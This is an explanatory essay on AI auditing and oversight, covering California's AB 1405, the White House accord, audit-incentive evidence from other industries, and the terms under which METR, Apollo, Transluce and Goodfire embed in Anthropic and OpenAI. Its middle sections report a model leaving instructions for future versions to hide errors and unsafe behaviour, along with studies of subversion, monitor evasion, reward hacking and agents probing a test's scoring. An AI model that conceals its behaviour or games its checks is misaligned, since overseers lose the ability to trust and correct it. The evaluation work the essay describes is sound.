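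From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with the state's AI rules to register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work, and their reports must describe any important gaps in the evidence they were given. But registration is much weaker than accreditation, because applicants describe their own methods and qualifications, and the law does not require the agency to test their competence before listing them. Legislators also dropped a ban on auditors taking a job with a client within a year of an audit. The final law forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor can still hope to be hired afterwards.

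The White House accord of September 2026 covers more of the leading American developers than any state audit has so far, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company promises to control its models' behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or test method.

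It also doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified, as Desai points out. Her firm would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but she is right. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and have it review a single product for two weeks. Another could give a firm with no ties to it access to all its systems for a year, and both companies could claim to have kept the same promise.

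## What studies of certification in other industries found

The White House accord lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, as firms in many other industries already do. Studies of those industries have found that certified firms sometimes perform better than uncertified ones and sometimes worse. Certifiers often slant their reports about clients who pay them, but a randomised trial in India found that they become much more honest when someone else chooses, pays and checks them.

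### Privacy seals

In the early 2000s, many websites paid private certifiers for a seal meant to assure visitors that their personal data would be safe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy than sites without them. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software entered a different email address in each website form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

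A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Edelman's figures imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have a TRUSTe seal. He attributes this to adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the least trustworthy sites apply more often because they gain the most from it.

TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. It had revoked only two seals in ten years. It decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 required a member to change anything. One certified company made advertising software that reinstalled itself disguised as a printer driver.

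TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's findings, because the applicants may have been much worse than average to begin with. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified how sites handled privacy, whereas SiteAdvisor mostly measured junk mail and spyware. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But the FTC (2015), the main American consumer-protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013. BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did seem to identify safer sites to a limited extent.

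Edelman suggests that some website visitors are slow to learn that a seal is worthless, so a certifier whose first clients are reputable can sell that reputation to worse clients later. The first AI developers to seek a new certificate may likewise be the careful ones, and their good record would be weak evidence that later applicants are careful too.

### Industry codes and management standards

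In 1984, a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical industry's trade association launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve their safety and reduce pollution, but at first no outsider checked whether they did. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

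The study is strong evidence against assuming that a company is improving because it has signed a code that nobody enforces. It does not prove that joining caused the slower progress, because members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires suitable procedures but not particular results, and companies pay outside auditors to certify them. In two studies published in 2005, Potoski and Prakash found that certified American plants complied better with clean-air law and reduced their emissions more than similar uncertified plants. They used statistical methods to allow for better-run plants being more likely to seek certification, but such methods can't completely rule out that this explains the difference.

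This is the most encouraging evidence for process certificates in AI. The outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than the early Responsible Care program. However, American plants also had to report their emissions and undergo government inspections, so someone was likely to notice if a certified plant kept polluting. AI developers face much less required reporting and government inspection.

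A study of random inspections gives more convincing evidence than the certification studies because the firms did not volunteer. California's workplace-safety agency randomly inspects some firms in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. But the inspectors worked for a government that could impose fines, so the study doesn't show that certification without legal force would have the same effect.

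### The trial in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that might cause heavy pollution have to submit an audit every year. Auditors visit three times and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Before the trial, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Under its rules, the state could disqualify dishonest auditors, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

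Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly put 233 plants under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors got a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
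- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare honesty in the two systems.

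| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of particles in chimney gas that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of the same particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that they were making up figures that would attract no attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that false reports continued.

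The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had independent teams measure pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network that supported the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

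The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Plants just above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the overall effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules strongly influenced it. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

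### What the trial can and cannot credit

The trial is strong evidence that the four changes together made auditors more honest. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave much the same result as the trial overall. This shows that the new system did not simply attract better auditors.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, which is sensible but which they did not test. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still make up the readings. An auditor who was not randomly assigned would still profit from being known as lenient, and one whose fee was too low could not afford to do the work.

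There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts, accuracy-based pay and back-checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they thought someone might check those plants too.

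In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software to choose the auditor. Plants pay a fixed price, so a plant can pay for its audit without choosing the auditor. J-PAL does not mention back-checks or pay for accuracy in its account of the state-wide system. If the state left them out, the trial's results may not apply to that system. Even the trial's full set of measures might work less well over time if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

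### How banks shopped for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. Scholl points out that if an agency refused to give a security AAA, the safest rating, the bank could try another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

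A bank that shops around for a rating can mislead investors even if every rating agency is honest. If three agencies each make a random error in rating a security and the bank publishes only the most favourable rating, that rating will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the agencies' error. Securities that are harder to judge produce larger errors, so the bank gains more by shopping around. Many AI safety measurements are also noisy, so a developer that shopped for a favourable auditor would benefit in the same way.

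But evidence suggests that some agencies were also biased. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In another study they cite, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

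Reputation did not restrain the agencies, even though they had sold their opinions for decades and depended on investors' trust. One reason was that the consequences of a bad rating took years to appear. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, a false claim gained 100 and cost future profits worth 180. If the loss started ten years later, it would be worth only about 63 today, so the false claim would be profitable even if detection were certain. Investors also had few alternatives, because the leading agencies made similar mistakes and many regulations required ratings. An agency that refused to join the boom, by contrast, lost business immediately.

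In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that made banks pay upfront for ratings. This weakened one incentive for leniency, because an agency would get paid even if the bank disliked its opinion. But the bank could still choose a different agency next time.

### Few clients, few auditors and large fees

An AI auditor depends more on each client than an auditor in Gujarat did. The state let each audit team audit up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client would lose about 7% of its income. An AI auditor that earned its income equally from three developers would lose a third, and a moderate-assurance audit can cost more than $1 million. A developer can also deny an auditor access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues note that other kinds of auditor face similar pressures, but that mandatory audits and standard contracts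 give them more protection.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when there are only a few of them, which may be one advantage of a small market. They add that experience in the United States shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight, and the record of the rating agencies supports this.

Parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to use for AI:

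- **Random assignment.** Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If just four organisations could do a particular audit, a developer could disqualify one by hiring it for other work. Auditors also need months to learn how a developer operates, so assignments would probably have to last several years.
- **Back-checks.** A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. It can also repeat a test of how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company manages risk well.
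- **Pay for accuracy.** If accuracy means agreeing with a second team, auditors gain nothing by finding faults which that team will miss. Planted faults would be a better basis for pay, because the organiser knows the right answer.

Back-checks look like the easiest part to adopt. If an independent body repeats a random 20% of an auditor's tests, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated. This works no matter how few auditors there are, as long as the developer gives the independent body the same access as the auditor.

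Gujarat's audits were also compulsory. Most laws that give outside AI assessors a formal role make using them optional, according to a paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026). Developers can then choose whether to apply for certification, as websites did with TRUSTe, which is how it came to certify so many bad sites. Careless developers are less likely to seek a demanding certificate, because they would have to spend more to get it.

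### The dispute over a market of verifiers

Scholl argues that licensing private verifiers would not by itself keep them strict, because the rating agencies had government approval too. He also doubts that punishment would restrain verifiers. Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm for the fraudulent energy company Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000.

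His most distinctive argument is that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, because they want more features and other people would bear much of the harm. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, wants strict fire inspections because they could lose the building. If AI buyers do prefer leniency, competition would not make verifiers stricter, even if customers understood exactly what each certificate meant.

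Supporters of licensed verifiers think the government can supply the discipline that customers do not. According to Fathom, the verifiers would be fully independent of industry, and the public would have a democratic say in the outcomes they check. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes letting developers pick their verifiers, but it also describes supporters' argument that fixed rules soon go out of date, whereas competing verifiers could keep their methods current.

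Supporters rightly argue that governments lack expertise, but this weakens their answer to Scholl, because a government can take away a bad verifier's licence only if it can tell that the verifier is bad. The TRUSTe and Gujarat cases suggest that it would need to test verifiers' work regularly rather than wait for complaints. A verifier also isn't fully independent of industry if its income depends on developers choosing it.

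Two American plans differ on whether verification should be voluntary. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Compulsory verification would prevent careless developers from opting out, but they could still look for a lenient verifier.

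Governments could also make verifiers liable for the harm their clients cause. The paper on Oxford Law Blogs rejects strict liability, under which a verifier would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong, and recommends rules on audit transparency and how audit firms govern themselves. Strict liability would discourage leniency, but a small non-profit could not pay for a catastrophe and might stop auditing. Transparency would make it easier for others to see which verifiers were lenient, although the conflict of interest would remain.

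### Who should pay

AI assessors currently get most of their money from developers and philanthropists. Each source of funding creates a different risk:

| Who pays | Why the auditor might be honest | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which picks the auditor | It wants to protect its reputation or licence | A harsh report could lose it the client |
| A levy on developers, paid into a common pool | No single developer controls its income | The industry may influence whoever runs the pool |
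| The government, from taxes | Its budget does not depend on developers | Politicians may want a particular result |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a risk | The insurer does not pay for harm above the policy limit |
| Philanthropists | It needs no income from developers | It may avoid findings that its donors would dislike |

Brundage and colleagues recommend no single way of funding audits because there is so little evidence, but they think funding from insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They also suggest even a small levy could pay for many more audits. For example, a levy of 0.01% on annual revenue of $40 billion would raise $4 million, roughly the yearly cost of a high-assurance audit of one company.

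Trout (2024) proposes a larger scheme in which developers would have to pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. The fees would fund risk modelling and safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient methods. Effective compute is easier to measure than safety, but if the fee depended on it alone, two developers who used the same amount would pay the same fee even if only one had good safeguards.

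AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance because insurers would have their own money at stake when they judged a developer's risks. An article from the Institute for Law and AI explains why an insurer may take more care than its customers. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbouring houses, which doesn't benefit its owner but does benefit an insurer that covers the whole street. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

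Insurers would need to know what they were insuring, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they often cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not produce a good system for verifying customers' security. An insurer can raise its prices to cover an unknown risk instead of paying to investigate it.

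The central pool in the Gujarat trial was money raised for the study, so the trial did not test a levy or insurance. It suggests that moving payment to a pool would achieve little if developers still chose their auditors and nobody checked the results. With only about a dozen leading AI developers, a similar trial of them would be too small to reveal much. Researchers could instead randomise individual audit tasks, such as testing one safeguard on one version of a model, and compare how many planted faults auditors report under different payment rules.

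## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Even an independent auditor can check only what it has access to. Outside testers have usually worked on an early version of a model shortly before its release, as in much of OpenAI's outside testing since GPT-4. This lets them find out how the model responds to their requests, but not whether training rewarded it for misleading its graders, what it does when the company's own staff use it, or whether managers ignored a warning.

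Outside evaluators also have little time. WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that OpenAI agreed to give the biosecurity group SecureBio five working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. If a group fails to break a biological safeguard in four days, that is little evidence that an attacker with a month would also fail.

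An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators, but the two companies have given them very different amounts of access.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. As a first step, he wanted every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged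 the same day that OpenAI would match it.

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. The developer does not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings.
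- **Several evaluators.** They cover different risks and can report where they disagree with one another or with the company.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report does not lead to a lawsuit or a loss of funding.
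- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to staff privately.

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to a later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations.

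### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it is creating three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, and METR is so far the only organisation in that tier.

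OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, have published detailed terms of their own:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
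| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can see | Code, data and selected models needed to check four agreed claims | A handful of models, with their written reasoning; selected tests and records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
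| What the company can remove from a report | Information in narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Trade secrets and other non-public information; anything about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of information is missing, and whether it agrees with the removal | How the removal affects its conclusions | Whether the removal meaningfully affected its conclusions |

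Accounts differ on how Anthropic's terms treat customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA lists them as off limits to METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes them as information that Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR could use information it had seen to reach its conclusions, even if it wasn't allowed to publish it.

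The most unusual term in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is the attestation rule. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong about what happened in another team. But it gives OpenAI the most control over claims about its own conduct, for which employees are often the best source. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a safety test, Apollo would need either a document proving it or OpenAI's agreement. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces the problem, since repeated refusals would look suspicious.

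OpenAI's choice of which employees the evaluators talk to could matter even more. Suppose 10 of 200 employees know about a skipped test, and the evaluators can talk to 20. A random 20 would include at least one of the ten about two times in three, but a company that picks the 20 itself can leave out all ten.

### What the evaluators will test

Apollo will look for *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on itself or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

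1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, monitors could detect it.

An outsider with an ordinary account could begin to check only the second claim. The fourth claim affects how much weight the second and third deserve, because a clean record is weak evidence if a model could hide its reasoning. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and one on the other three.

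There is already some evidence against the first claim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI disclosed this itself, so Apollo's work will be most valuable if it finds something the company missed or left out.

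METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run to date of *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors did not detect, and it can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). This may be more useful than another round of testing, because OpenAI's published safety results depend on these tests.

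The fourth organisation, Goodfire, develops tools for examining a model's internal workings. It will use them to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It could well make the models safer, but it will give outsiders less independent evidence than the other three assessments.

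None of the four assessments is mainly about dangerous biological help. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So for now, embedding evaluators will do little to help outsiders check the biological safeguard.

### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

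Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the Forum's condition on access, and OpenAI's arrangements do not. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, though it will publicly report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

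OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators. Four organisations are working on related questions at OpenAI with different methods, so one may catch what another misses. Only METR has deep access at Anthropic, and nobody else has seen enough to contradict its findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have some evaluators whose independence is open to question. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing power. But Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to encourage companies to use Anthropic's tools. The Forum's letter rules out significant business of this kind. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer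 down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but if it might later sell to OpenAI, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but its agreement bans it from publishing any results about such models. This ban is the most serious departure on transparency. The Forum accepts redactions that protect particular interests, but the ban withholds all results about a whole class of systems, including those that outsiders have no other way to test. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a warning, but the public would not know that Transluce had given one.

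Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter two months before his organisation announced these terms. Accepting them was still defensible, because limited access produces more evidence than none and Transluce has been open about the limits. It also shows how weak the evaluators' position is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that this will change only when the law requires outside evaluation.

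### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics argue that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not authorised approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

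According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

Mowshowitz is more positive about the programme. He considers the evaluators credible and their questions important, and he points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He adds that OpenAI's announcement does not mention that commitment and instead cites the White House accord, which requires much less.

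OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not met its pledge. Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce says it doesn't have it. It is less clear whether OpenAI is backing away from the pledge or starting with limited access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Outsiders will then be able to see whether the terms improve.

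### The dismissals at OpenAI

By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety employees, who then voiced fears about its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

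OpenAI says the new programme is the beginning of its work with embedded evaluators. NPR's story does not give the company's reasons for dismissing the three, so it leaves open whether OpenAI punished them for their views. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the firings as evidence of the dangers of self-regulation. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more narrowly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Her conclusion is easier to defend because it holds whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

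The dismissals could also weaken the new assessments. Evaluators rely on employees to point out problems the evaluators would not have thought to look for. If employees see a company dismiss a colleague who worked closely with outside investigators, even for a good reason, they may be more careful about what they tell the next investigators.

### The same questions for Anthropic

Anthropic's written terms are better, but Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, decides what to redact and can end the arrangement. Gyges argues that METR therefore cannot be a meaningful check on the company. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

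In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. So METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, and Anthropic did not shut it out for doing so. But this is only one case, and the criticism did not threaten a product launch. Finding that a nearly finished model was unsafe would strain the relationship much more.

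Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR interviewed staff and examined internal data. In November, the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a serious test of Anthropic's approach to redaction. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

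Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the reasons for the speed-up would show competitors how to speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said this assessment began before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

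His argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same information is commercially valuable. Readers cannot tell which reason mattered more. Instead of Anthropic's own account, they now have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself describes as open to several interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could review the hidden evidence and publish whether it agrees, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. This would disclose nothing new to competitors.

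### What inside access has found so far

METR had worked with non-public evidence well before the pledges. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic let METR read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages removed from the public version of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

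These reviews checked whether a company's published argument matches the evidence it keeps private, which no test of a finished model could do. The March review was reassuring on that point. The May review showed that a company's argument can still be too weak to support its conclusion.

The November assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to McCandlish's summary, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own, but development could speed up further. Anthropic's customers could not observe any of this. The assessment also matters for the September pledge, since a promise to slow down means little unless someone can measure how fast a company is developing AI.

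Outside researchers also worked inside OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two from METR and one from another non-profit were initially given two days on site, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR needed access to the agents' records to explain their behaviour.

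But to read every message in six eight-hour days, the three researchers would have had to get through about eight a minute. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The findings are therefore better evidence about the records the researchers read closely than about what happened overall.

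Companies have also given evaluators more freedom to publish, at least in some projects. In a pilot in early 2026, METR assessed the risks from several companies' internal use of AI. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, and it considers this a meaningful improvement.

### Money, size and bank examiners

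METR is funded by donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to pay for several high-assurance audits at the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, but companies give it free access to their models. METR has acknowledged that this access, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

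Evaluators who know a developer's secrets also become targets for theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later searched METR's public systems systematically for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such incidents give developers a legitimate reason to restrict access, and evaluators will need strong security to argue against those restrictions.

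Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Both learn from daily contact with the organisation and not just from the documents it chooses to send. But bank examiners have legal authority over the bank, which METR does not have over Anthropic. A bank cannot choose its supervisor, send its examiners away or decide which of their findings its regulator may act on.

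Bank examiners also have much larger teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that big banks have resident teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time just keeping up with what they can now read. Krell's firm works in the same line of business, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his argument. Six people can check a few important claims well, but they can't check a whole company.

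Bank examiners can grow too close to the banks they supervise, even when they have legal powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture that was too deferential to banks, and one employee told him they had seen examiners adopt the bank's point of view within weeks. Embedded AI evaluators face a similar risk because they share an office with the people they assess, come from the same small profession and may want to work for an AI company later.

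Rotating evaluators would help, but each new team would have to start from scratch. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can make it harder for an evaluator to go straight from assessing a company to working for it. Having several organisations work inside the same company at once may protect better, because each would know that another could expose a lenient report. This works only if they examine some of the same claims, but OpenAI's four evaluators mostly have separate tasks.
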